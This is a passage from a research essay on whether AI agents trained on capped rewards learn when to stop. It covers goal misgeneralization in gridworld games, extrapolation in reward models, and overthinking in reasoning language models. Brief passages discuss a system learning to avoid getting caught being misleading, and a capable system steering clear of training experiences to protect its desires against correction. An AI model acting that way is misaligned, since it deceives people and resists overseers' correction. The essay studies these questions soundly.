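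Brown and Young model this with a simple rule. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises that sum only until it reaches a fixed level. If the level is 4 and the agent learns color and shape equally fast, an agent that starts from zero and trains on red crosses ends up valuing red at 2 and crosses at 2. If the agent already values crosses at 3 from earlier training, only 1 remains to be gained, so it ends up valuing red at 0.5 and crosses at 3.5. By analogy, an agent that already gets full reward because it values apples would have little left to gain from learning to value a basket of exactly five.

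The analogy is loose, though. Brown and Young changed the goal object between stages, whereas a capped reward stays the same and only the agent's skill changes. They trained each agent only once, so chance could have affected individual results. A version of their model that ignored the order of training also predicted the agents' preferences almost as well. They conclude that order has a real effect but accounts for a fairly small part of the variation.

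Elliott and colleagues' mouse shows that an early tendency can also disappear. It stopped heading for the top-left corner because it kept losing reward whenever the cheese was elsewhere. If the cheese is always in that corner during training, a mouse of this kind never learns to look for it anywhere else. Training resembles this second case when collecting surplus apples never reduces the reward. Once every attempt earns full reward, the score provides no basis for favoring one attempt over another.

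Before training reaches that point, miscounting can push a stopping rule upward, because aiming for a spare apple guards against stopping short. An agent that aims for five but stops at four in a tenth of its episodes loses 0.02 on average, and aiming for six removes the loss. A learner that does acquire a limit under a flat cap is therefore more likely to set it too high than too low, though the overshoot would be only an apple or two.

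Training can also keep changing a network after its score has leveled off. In every run by Elliott and colleagues that reached the final stage, the complexity estimate fell gradually while the mouse's behavior stayed nearly the same. Such a drift towards simpler representations might gradually remove a stopping rule that earns no reward, or it might remove an unrewarded habit of picking surplus apples. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the mouse had nothing to collect in excess.

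### Continuing a trend past the data

Some agents choose actions by estimating the value of their consequences. If such an agent has never had more than five apples, its estimate for twelve depends on how its network extrapolates.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained simple feedforward ReLU networks on curves and other functions, then examined their predictions outside the range of the data. The predictions turned into straight lines almost immediately, with a linear fit (R²) above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues also proved that the slope settles to a constant with distance from the origin in any direction. The proof covers two-layer networks of unlimited width under idealized training, but the experiments found the same behavior at various depths and widths.

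In the orchard, the true value of x apples is min(x, 5)/5. Between zero and five this is a straight line with a slope of 0.2. If a network learns that line and continues it, its estimate for twelve apples is

12 × 0.2 = 2.4

while the true value is 1. No reward in training ever exceeded 1, yet the agent would expect more than twice that and would keep picking. The slope outside the data needn't be exactly 0.2, because Xu and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the line becomes straight.

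This calculation assumes that the agent never saw in training what happens after the fifth apple, perhaps because every orchard was small or because the episode ended there. If some training orchards had eight apples and the agent took them all, the data would include a flat stretch from five to eight apples. A network that continued this trend would correctly estimate 1 for twelve apples. Extending trends can therefore favor the limit as well.

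The network's design also affects how it extrapolates. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) compares ordinary networks with ones that include layer normalization, a step that rescales the network's internal signals to a standard size. Beyond the training data, the predictions of ordinary networks typically continued the trend at the data's edge, while those of networks with even one normalization step soon leveled off. The paper also proves that the average prediction of an infinitely wide network with such a step stays bounded, however far the input is from the training data. The bound may still be far above the true value, so the agent could overestimate the value of twelve apples without expecting endless gains.

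*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows how such errors can affect the choice of actions in agents that learn from recorded experience and can't correct their estimates by trying things out. In recordings of a simulated hopping robot, actions averaged 62 percent of the maximum size. The actions with the highest estimated value averaged 95 percent, or 94 percent with layer normalization. In three other sets of recordings, the recorded actions averaged between 81 and 84 percent, and those with the highest estimated value averaged 98 or 99 percent. These figures measure the strength of movements rather than amounts collected, but the mechanism is the same as in the apple calculation.

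Other experiments suggest the opposite. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on increasingly unfamiliar images and text. The predictions often moved towards a constant, close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. They found that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so the terms that don't depend on the input dominate the output. The pattern held across eight datasets, though not for inputs designed to fool the network.

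For a network that minimizes squared error, the best single guess is the average of the training values. If the agent saw each count from zero to five equally often, this average is 0.5. The possible estimates for twelve apples then differ a great deal:

| What the network does outside its data | Estimate for 12 apples | Would 12 seem better than 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the straight line | 2.4 | yes |
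| Levels off above the true value | more than 1, but bounded | yes |
| Moves towards the training average | between 0.5 and 1 | no |
| Estimates correctly | 1 | no |

Xu and colleagues' experiments are closer to the case where the agent receives the count as a plain number, and Kang and colleagues' are closer to the case where it sees pictures of the orchard. Neither set of experiments involved an agent collecting anything.

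Even a badly wrong estimate may not affect behavior. Many agents use a critic only during training and act through a separate network, the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic of their coin-collecting agent had learned different proxy goals. If the critic would overvalue a basket of twelve but no such basket appeared in training, that error did not affect how the actor was trained.

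### Rewards learned from rankings

Designers sometimes train a network to supply the reward, using examples that people or programs have ranked from worse to better. Rankings give such a reward model a direction but no stopping point. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, made use of this in a method called T-REX. The reward model gives each demonstration i a total score Rᵢ and treats the probability that demonstration j is better than i as

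exp(Rⱼ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the rankings.

Suppose all the demonstrations have between zero and five apples, and the model scores each one as c times its number of apples. The formula then gives a probability that five apples are preferred to three of 0.88 if c = 1 and 0.98 if c = 2. A larger c fits the rankings better, so training increases it. Even at c = 1, the formula also gives a probability above 0.999 that twelve apples are preferred to five, though no demonstration had twelve.

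Brown and colleagues designed their method to extrapolate in this way because they wanted agents to do better than their teachers. The agents beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, they averaged 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. Higher scores were better in these games, so the lack of a stopping point did no harm. Extrapolation sometimes failed, as in Pong, where the learned reward favored long games without a clear win or loss.

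A reward model could learn the cap if its data included comparisons of five apples with twelve that people had marked as equally good. When Brown and colleagues collected rankings from people online, they dropped every pair for which the most common answer was "Not Sure" or two answers tied for most common. That is reasonable when the aim is to find out which option is better, but it would remove the comparisons that show the point at which more stops being better.

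*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) notes that ranking-based methods don't apply when there are no strict preferences to learn from. It also proves that such methods can settle on a badly wrong reward even when the demonstrations nearly determine the right one. The proof constructs datasets where this happens, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

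Their own method starts from a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result, and keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. If the designers state that a demonstrator who stops at five and one who takes twelve both do as well as possible, the method rules out "more is better", because under that reward the first demonstrator would fall short. The designers still have to know about the cap and state it.

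### Reasons to expect a limit

"Stop when done" can be a very simple rule if the agent can see that it is done. If a green light comes on when the basket holds five apples, the agent only has to link the light to standing still and doesn't need to count. A coding assistant that reads "all tests passed" is in a similar position. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument that a goal is hardest to represent when the system's observations contain little information about how to achieve it. They argue that humans can have short internal models of food and pain because both relate directly to what people sense.

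A visible threshold makes the limit easier to learn, but the reward still has to favor stopping there. Suppose a light turns on when an apple-picking agent reaches its limit. If the reward doesn't penalize extra apples, an agent that ignores the light scores as well as one that obeys it. Even an agent that learns to obey the light may keep picking past the limit in an orchard that has no light.

Language models have a further advantage because their training data includes many descriptions of people doing enough and stopping. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* conjectures that this knowledge could make the intended behavior the simplest fit to imperfect feedback, so that training would correct some of the designers' errors. Steven Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), doubts that the intended goal is generally the simpler one. "Don't be misleading" and "don't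 get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes, and Byrnes expects a system to learn not to get caught first, because getting caught has immediate consequences. Neither view is based on an experiment with capped objectives.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) questions whether training would produce a maximizer. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations, rather than giving the agent a goal. If a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a can, the robot may learn to grab trash whenever some appears near the center of its view. The essay mainly argues against the idea that agents will come to seek reward itself, but it also applies to the greedy apple picker.

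A habit of picking any apple within reach has no built-in limit, but it is much less than a plan to get as many apples as possible. An agent with this habit would overshoot in a dense orchard, but in a bare one it would stop rather than look for another apple. Reinforcement can also build a limit into a habit. For example, Turner suggests that reward might create the thought that one shouldn't buy pizza when mostly full.

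Turner accepts that learned habits can broaden, and expects an intelligent agent's trash-related computations to become active in a wide range of situations and steer towards a future in which the trash is gone. An apple picker could develop in the same way. Turner's argument covers methods that directly reinforce actions, and explicitly leaves out the effect of first training a language model on text. Brown and Young's maze experiments provide some evidence that learned tendencies extend beyond the exact situations of training. Their agents pursued unfamiliar objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more kinds of objects.

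Byrnes considers how long training should keep changing the desires of a hypothetical "brain-like" AI, in which one process learns facts about the world and another updates desires so that they predict reward. Byrnes attributes goal misgeneralization to desires that didn't update when they should have. Updating can also fit desires too closely to a flawed reward, so that the system exploits the flaws.

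This suggests a way for later training to remove an early desire for more, even though the total score never falls. Suppose the agent earns 0.2 for each apple up to the fifth and has come to expect 0.2 from every apple. It picks a sixth and gets nothing. If each such disappointment lowers its expectation for surplus apples by a tenth, then after 20 of them the expectation is

0.2 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.024

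A learner can detect the cap from the individual rewards but not from their totals. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case in which a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent whose goal is to press buttons behaves the same as one whose goal is light, but the delay before the reward shows that the reward comes from the lamp.

For the correction to work, the agent has to distinguish surplus apples from the first five, and its expectations have to drive its actions. Even then, it becomes only indifferent to the sixth apple, not opposed to it, so an old habit of picking might continue. But a greedy agent brings about its own correction, since it keeps taking surplus apples and finding that they earn no reward, unless the training orchards never hold more than five.

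A more capable system could avoid the correction on purpose. If it understands how training changes its desires, it might stay away from experiences that would change them, which Byrnes compares to never trying cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted. If it can protect its desires this way, which ones it keeps depends on which it acquired early, and that may depend on details of the training environment or on chance.

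## Game-playing agents that collect more than they need

Nobody seems to have built the apple orchard environment, but two teams published similar games in 2022. Their agents learned to gather something useful and, when circumstances changed, kept gathering it after it stopped being useful. None of these games has a capped reward, so they test the related question of whether an agent that learns to get more of a helpful thing also learns when it has enough.

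### Surplus keys

Langosco and colleagues used an earlier version of Keys and Chests, the maze game in which the agent uses up a key to open each chest and earns a reward only for opening chests. The agent sees the game as an image that shows its keys in the top right corner.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. An agent that picks up k keys in a maze with c chests can open at most

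min(k, c)

chests, which has the same form as the flat cap. Suppose a training maze has four keys and eight chests. Every key can then open a chest, and the agent can never reach the level part of the formula. In a test maze with eight keys and four chests, the formula levels off after the fourth key.

The trained agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this goal because keys gave it more frequent feedback than chests did.

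This agent loses little reward by detouring for surplus keys, because its discount factor was 0.999. It loses much more if it never opens the remaining chests.

The average return was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. The most an agent can earn depends on how many keys and chests a maze contains, so this difference doesn't measure how much return the agent lost by collecting surplus keys. Langosco and colleagues saw the same kind of behavior across several training runs but don't report how many surplus keys the agent collected.

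### What the agent was after

The agent chased keys already in its inventory, which casts doubt on the phrase "as many keys as possible". An agent that wanted to own many keys would have no reason to do this. A habit of heading for anything that looks like a key would explain the behavior, and this explanation fits Turner's view that reward strengthens habits.

Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain what their agents did, but they tested this only in CoinRun. During training, the coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the episode. An agent that later ran past a coin in the middle of a level might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and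 every time it went through and kept moving right.

The critic had learned something different from the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from various stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference. In a typical level with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so the actor would have stayed there or come back if it had followed the critic.

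One training process had therefore produced two different proxies, even though the actor and the critic share the part of the network that processes the image. Langosco and colleagues point out that this mismatch could lead to the wrong behavior even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. In the orchard, a critic might correctly estimate that twelve apples are worth no more than five while the actor keeps picking, so the critic's estimates alone can't show how the agent will behave.

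Watching the agent overshoot once isn't enough either. An agent that wants as many apples as possible should search for apples when none are in sight and ignore a picture of an apple on a wall, while one that just grabs apples when it sees them should not search and should go for the picture. A test like the permeable wall could separate the two explanations, but Langosco and colleagues did not run one on their key-gathering agent.

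*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later studied a version of the game with a proxy goal that rewards keys for their own sake, as well as chests. The researchers chose that definition to measure behavior, so it doesn't settle what the 2022 agent was pursuing.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues changed only how long the game lasts. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield earns no points.

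Each shield removes one monster, so the agent needs at most five to remove them all. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards. The agent can see the whole grid and the number of shields it holds, so it has the information it needs to switch.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. For each training length, they trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and ran each of the other eight for 100 episodes.

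The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Monsters were almost always present in the short episodes, so a general preference for shields worked well. In the longer test, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, which left them in a situation they had rarely met in training. Shah and colleagues published videos in which such an agent keeps collecting many extra shields on a grid without monsters.

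The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moves at random, which suggests they were no longer seeking shields. They had learned when to stop from ordinary episodes that lasted long enough to include a stretch without monsters.

The 25-step agents still collected some apples. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit the short episodes, from preferring shields only when there are monsters to always preferring them, and place the agents' behavior in the middle. In their summary, the learned goal is to collect both apples and shields, which is far from a goal of collecting shields without limit. The game couldn't have shown such a goal very clearly anyway, because the inventory holds at most ten.

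Training contained evidence against the broader preference, since the agents earned points for the apples they ate but never for picking up a shield. They also trained for at least three billion steps, until their performance had settled. This weakens the hope that a learner will notice which actions earn nothing. A shield had no immediate reward, but it usually prevented a later loss, and the agents rarely reached the point where it didn't. A surplus apple, by contrast, never prevents a loss unless the agent can drop or miscount apples.

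It is unclear how often this would happen in a game that nobody had designed to produce it. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were built to show goal misgeneralization and so provide little information about how likely it is. The team later said that Monster Gridworld also needed a good deal of adjusting. In one early version, the agents ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the designers made the monsters faster.

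### Felling the forest, then sparing it

Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent, mentioned earlier as an example of a learner that starts out clumsy, shows what can happen when overdoing something eventually hurts. Its world, Tree Gridworld, is a grid of 10 by 10 squares that begins with ten trees. Each tree it chops down earns 1 point, with no limit on the total. New trees grow at random, and they grow faster when more trees are standing. With n trees on the grid, the chance of a new one is

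r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

as long as n is below ten. The formula gives these values:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.29 |

If this chance applies at every step, a forest of nine trees produces up to 0.29 new trees per step. An agent that keeps the forest at that size could harvest ten trees in about 35 steps and keep harvesting indefinitely. Felling all ten trees at once earns the same ten points, but the next tree then takes a million steps on average to appear.

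The agent acts and learns continuously in 256 copies of the grid, with no episode resets to restore a forest it has destroyed. At first it moves at random and rarely hits a tree, so most grids have ten trees. As it gets better at chopping, its reward rises and the forests shrink. It keeps chopping when only one to three trees remain, and most grids end up bare. The agent then gets almost no reward for a long time. If all 256 grids were bare, a new tree would appear somewhere among them only about every 3,900 steps.

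The agent eventually recovered. It first stopped seeking out trees when three or fewer were left, and the forests began to grow back. By the end it left the trees alone when there were six or fewer, chopped readily when there were seven or more, and usually had between six and nine standing. Shah and colleagues show one training run in detail and report the same pattern in the others.

To measure this restraint, they saved the policy at various points in training and tested each version with a fixed number of trees, replacing every felled tree immediately. The agent's "affinity" for trees was

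(agent's return − random policy's return) / (greedy policy's return − random policy's return)

where the greedy policy always goes for trees. If random movement fells 4 trees in a test, the greedy policy 24 and the agent 14, then the affinity is (14 − 4)/(24 − 4) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the agent shows no more interest in trees than a random walker, and 1 means that it chops as eagerly as the greedy policy. The measure has a weakness, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge. During training the last few trees tend to be far from the agent, because it has already felled the near ones, whereas the test places trees at random.

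This kind of score would suit the apple gatherer well because it separates what the agent tends to do at each count from what its surroundings allow it to do.

The result shows that even a small network can learn a fairly sharp threshold, at least when it can observe the relevant number directly. The agent may still have the goal of felling as many trees as possible, since sparing the last six is the best way to fell a large number over time. It learned this restraint from a reward that rose with every tree felled and collapsed when the forest did. Under a flat cap where surplus apples carry no penalty, the reward never collapses, so the agent gets no similar signal to stop.

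Shah and colleagues also tried a version in which a bare grid stays bare forever. The agent cut down every tree there too. It could never recover, because it needed further reward to learn to harvest less, and the trees were the only source.

### One redundant question

The fourth example from 2022 involves a language model and no reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten sample dialogues. In each, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression with two unknown variables, such as j + o − 6. The computer asks for the value of each variable and then gives the answer.

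Shah and colleagues then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. At every turn they measured the probability that the model would ask a question and the probability that it would give an answer. With one or three unknowns, it asked the right number of questions. With none, it asked an unnecessary question, such as "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2. The prompt had described a computer that gives the value of an expression when all the variables are known. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the model always asked at least one question before answering.

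Gopher had learned to ask at least one question, but there is no sign that it had learned to ask as many as possible. When the user replied that 6 was 6, it answered 8. If it had learned to maximize questions, it should also have asked superfluous ones about expressions with one unknown, and it generally didn't.

The example is useful mainly as a warning that an agent can do more than necessary because it learned a fixed routine, in which case the excess stays small however much room there is for more. An apple gatherer that brings home six apples from an orchard with a hundred would be a similar case. To distinguish a fixed routine from an unbounded goal, the designers would have to vary the supply and see whether the excess grows with it.

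### How closely the games resemble a capped reward

The reward has no limit in any of the three games, since each additional chest opened, apple collected or tree felled earns more. But the things the agent gathers or does to earn that reward are useful only up to a point. A key is worth having only if there is a chest for it, and a shield only if there is a monster.

This matches the step reward better than the flat cap. Under the step, apples are only a means of getting to five, much as keys are a means of opening chests. Extra work on code that has yet to pass its tests is likewise a means of passing them. Under the flat cap, the apples themselves earn reward, but only up to the limit. That might make the limit easier to learn than it was for the key gatherer, or the direct reward might make apples more attractive in general, and we can't tell which from the games.

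A more important difference concerns what happened to surplus in training.

| Agent | Did training include a surplus? | Did the surplus cost reward in training? | What the agent did with a surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and Chests | no | – | went after all the keys |
| Monster Gridworld, 25 steps | rarely | yes, time for apples | took some extra shields |
| Monster Gridworld, 100 or 200 steps | yes | yes, time for apples | mostly left the shields |
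| Tree Gridworld, at the first peak in reward | rarely | yes, later trees | felled nearly everything |
| Tree Gridworld, at the end | yes | yes, later trees | spared the last six trees |

For Tree Gridworld, "surplus" means trees that the agent would have done better to leave standing. Agents consistently collected too much if they had rarely or never met a surplus, and held back if they had often met a harmful one. But no agent in the table often met a harmless surplus, which is the case that distinguishes a capped reward. Agents that often met one might keep collecting it because nothing discourages them, or they might stop because it earns no reward. The 2022 games are compatible with either outcome.

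The experiments support one part of the worry about capped objectives. If the training orchards never hold more than five apples, the agent is like the key gatherer, and overshoot in an orchard with more apples would be unsurprising. The experiments also suggest that the overshoot may be partial, since the 25-step agents still ate apples and the key gatherer still opened chests.

### Studies with bounded rewards

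No published study appears to combine a capped or saturating reward with a test for excess in new situations. Metoyer comes closest, in the experiments with three artificial needs described earlier. Besides the runs with an action that reset the needs, Metoyer included runs in which the agent could relieve them only through the game, by picking up the key, opening the door or seeing something new. The needs grew back a little at each step, so the agent could get relief more than once by dropping the key and picking it up again.

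Metoyer counted how many of 20 training runs ended with an agent that did this persistently, meaning more than five paid repeats per episode without solving the task reliably. The result depended heavily on how fast the needs grew:

| Growth of each need per step | Runs with persistent repeats |
|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

At an even faster growth rate of 1/20, the persistent repeaters averaged a discounted return of about −0.94 on 200 sample layouts, because they left the other two needs unrelieved while they handled the key. Each of those layouts had a solution that returned at least 0.97. Metoyer therefore treats the behavior as a failure of learning, not as something the reward favors.

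Metoyer tested whether persistent repeats arise because the habit takes hold before the agent has found the goal. When agents started in the same room as the goal early in training, 10 of 20 runs still ended in persistent repeats, compared with 9 of 20 without this help. A much bigger difference came from a technical setting that rescales the training method's estimates of how good each action was within each small batch of data. At a growth rate of 1/40, persistent repeats appeared in 27 of 60 runs with the rescaling on, as it normally is, and in none of 60 with it off. The habit did not last in a second game, where agents picked up the key many times early in training but only once or twice per episode by the end.

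The study is relevant because its agents overdid an action whose total reward was limited. But Metoyer measured the excess in the task they trained on, and handling one key repeatedly is different from hoarding keys. The needs also grew back, so another pick-up could bring more reward, whereas items beyond a flat cap bring none. In control runs that rewarded each event only once per episode, all 20 agents solved the task. This is somewhat encouraging for capped rewards, but those runs had no surplus for the agents to collect.

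In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found that two language models often drifted into maximizing a quantity they were supposed to keep near a target. The study tested existing models and did not train any on a capped objective.

The tools for the missing experiment largely exist. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes gridworlds for exposing agents that maximize where they should stop. One of them, Food Homeostasis, gives the agent a positive score for eating and negative scores for having had too little or too much food. Together these scores discourage excess, so the game is closer to a two-sided target than to a flat cap. Keeping only the penalty for too little food would make it a flat cap.

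Pihlakas's software uses different layouts for training and testing and lets experimenters change the size of the map and the amount of food. They could train one group of agents where food is always scarce and another where there is often a free surplus, then test both as the supply grows much larger. The amount each agent eats past the threshold would show whether it had learned the limit, a habit of eating slightly more than the limit, or a general preference for more.

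## Language models that reason too long or overshoot stated targets

Unlike the agents in the 2022 games, some language models train on a capped reward. An answer to a math problem earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps often improve their chance of being right. Reasoning length, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes), therefore resembles the number of apples under the step reward. But the threshold applies to correctness, and the model gets no signal of how much reasoning is enough.

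### Growth under a right-or-wrong reward

The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it from a model that had only learned to predict text, using reinforcement learning alone. Each answer earned equally weighted rewards for accuracy and format, neither of which depended on length.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 US high-school math competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where these models reconsider something.

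The training algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each question and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers are right and all have the correct format. The average accuracy reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so training doesn't favor a one-line answer over a rambling one. If the model picks up a habit of long reasoning on hard questions, training on easy ones doesn't correct it.

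*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, points out that an answer that reaches the maximum length is cut off and earns zero reward, even if its reasoning was valid. DeepSeek set this maximum at 32,768 tokens and doubled it at step 8,200 of 10,400. Both accuracy and length jumped at that point, so the old limit had probably been holding both down. The additional tokens were earning reward, so this growth is poor evidence that the model prefers to reason longer than the reward favors.

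In two of the replications, answer length leveled off well below the maximum. Light-R1 allowed 24,000 tokens, and its answers settled at about 9,000 during training. DAPO allowed 16,000, and its answers settled at around 5,000. Models that had learned to reason for as long as possible should have kept moving towards the limit. Cut-offs could explain part of the leveling off, since some answers could have reached 24,000 tokens even with an average of 9,000.

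Training with a right-or-wrong reward also doesn't always make answers longer. *Rank-R1* (2025) trained models to rank passages of text by relevance. Their reward rose throughout training, but their answers did not get noticeably longer. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), models that had already learned to follow instructions became more accurate while their answers shrank sharply and then stabilized. When the researchers then rewarded length directly, answers became much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same.

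These results suggest that length grows when a task makes it useful. *Rank-R1* gives this as one reason for the difference from R1-Zero, because ranking passages needs less reasoning than math. The other reason it gives is that R1-Zero began as a plain text predictor, whereas the ranking models already reasoned fairly sensibly before reinforcement learning.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, measured how much of this reasoning was unnecessary. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, reasoning models used on average 1,953 percent more tokens than conventional models, or about 20 times as many. QwQ-32B-Preview produced 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first took 39 tokens and was correct. Later ones counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

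Chen and colleagues defined outcome efficiency as the share of tokens a model has used when it first reaches the correct answer. For the 13 solutions it is

39 / 901 = 4.3 percent

They averaged this share across all questions in a test set, counting a question as zero if the model never found the right answer. The table compares a conventional model, Llama-3.3-70B, with two reasoning models on elementary-school problems (ASDIV) and competition problems (MATH500).

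| Test and model | Accuracy | Solutions per answer | Tokens per answer | Outcome efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV, Llama | 95.6% | 1.0 | 166 | 95.6% |
| ASDIV, QwQ | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% |
| ASDIV, DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% |
| MATH500, Llama | 75.4% | 1.0 | 553 | 75.4% |
| MATH500, QwQ | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% |
| MATH500, DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% |

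DeepSeek-R1 used about five times as many tokens as Llama on both the easy and the harder problems. It was 1.5 points more accurate on the easy problems and 21 points more accurate on the harder ones. The models differ in other ways too, so reasoning length may not account for all of the difference in accuracy.

Both reasoning models gave more solutions to easy competition problems than to hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels and 3.9 on the two hardest, although its total number of tokens rose with difficulty. A routine of solving a problem and then checking it a few times would produce roughly this pattern. An unlimited desire to reason seems a worse explanation, because a model with that desire could have continued for tens of thousands of tokens, whereas DeepSeek-R1 stopped after an average of 845 on the elementary-school problems.

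Some of the checking was also worthwhile under the reward. When a model reached the correct answer at any point, its first solution was correct in more than 92 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, up to 8 percent, a later solution supplied the correct answer. Imagine a model whose first solution is wrong 8 percent of the time. If each check catches half of the remaining errors and never spoils a correct answer, then after k checks the chance of being right is

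1 − 0.08 × 0.5^k

This gives 92 percent without checking, then 96, 98, 99 and 99.5 percent with successive checks. Each check helps less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. If the reward doesn't penalize tokens, another check always raises the expected reward, which is the same reason Arbital's broomstick keeps pouring water. Outcome efficiency counts these checks as waste because it is calculated in hindsight, but the model doesn't know when it checks that its first solution was correct.

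That defense hardly applies to 2 + 3, where the chance of an error is practically zero, and it doesn't explain the full length of QwQ's answers to harder questions. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each problem in a math training set. Among the correct ones, the shortest for each problem averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259. They also trained QwQ on streamlined versions of its own answers, which cut its tokens on MATH500 by 48.6 percent without reducing accuracy, so much of the original length earned no reward.

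### Overthinking in later models

Later benchmarks extended these measurements. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) tested for overthinking on simple questions outside math and science. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) pairs easy questions with harder ones. Models without a reasoning stage answered between 81 and 97 percent of the easy questions correctly, so most reasoning on them would be unnecessary. But Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning scored 97.4 percent on the easy set and only 32.1 percent on the hard one. Its overall score was 48.3, the harmonic mean of the two. This mean is low unless a model does well on both sets, so it works somewhat like a two-sided target for reasoning.

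By 2026, researchers were also reporting models that reasoned for so long that they never gave an answer. *HarnessBank* (2026) studied software that runs a language model as an agent and repairs its typical failures. With Qwen3.6-27B, the main failure in four of six domains was runaway reasoning, in which the model used up its budget and returned an empty turn. Two generations of Qwen had the same problem on long competition math.

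Switching reasoning off only after a runaway was the effective fix. On coding tasks, neither a budget 16 times as large nor switching reasoning off throughout helped as much. So the runaways were probably not just answers that needed a slightly larger budget, but the model still benefited from reasoning when it did not run away.

Unlike overshoot that leaves the score unchanged, this excess lowers it, because an empty turn fails the task. Metoyer's agents similarly repeated an action even though doing so reduced their return. *HarnessBank* also reports the opposite failure, in which a model finishes too early without verifying its work. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes a similar failure within single answers, where QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 often dropped a promising approach to a hard math problem too soon and tried another. They did this more in wrong answers, which used more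 tokens as a result. A preference for more reasoning is therefore at best a partial description of such models.

Some excessive output is even less related to the task. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on rules resembling those of invented languages. A Qwen model sometimes spent its entire token budget on reasoning before it reached an answer. A Llama model seemed to start translating as instructed but then kept repeating the same or nearly the same text. This repetition is weak evidence that the model was pursuing more translation.

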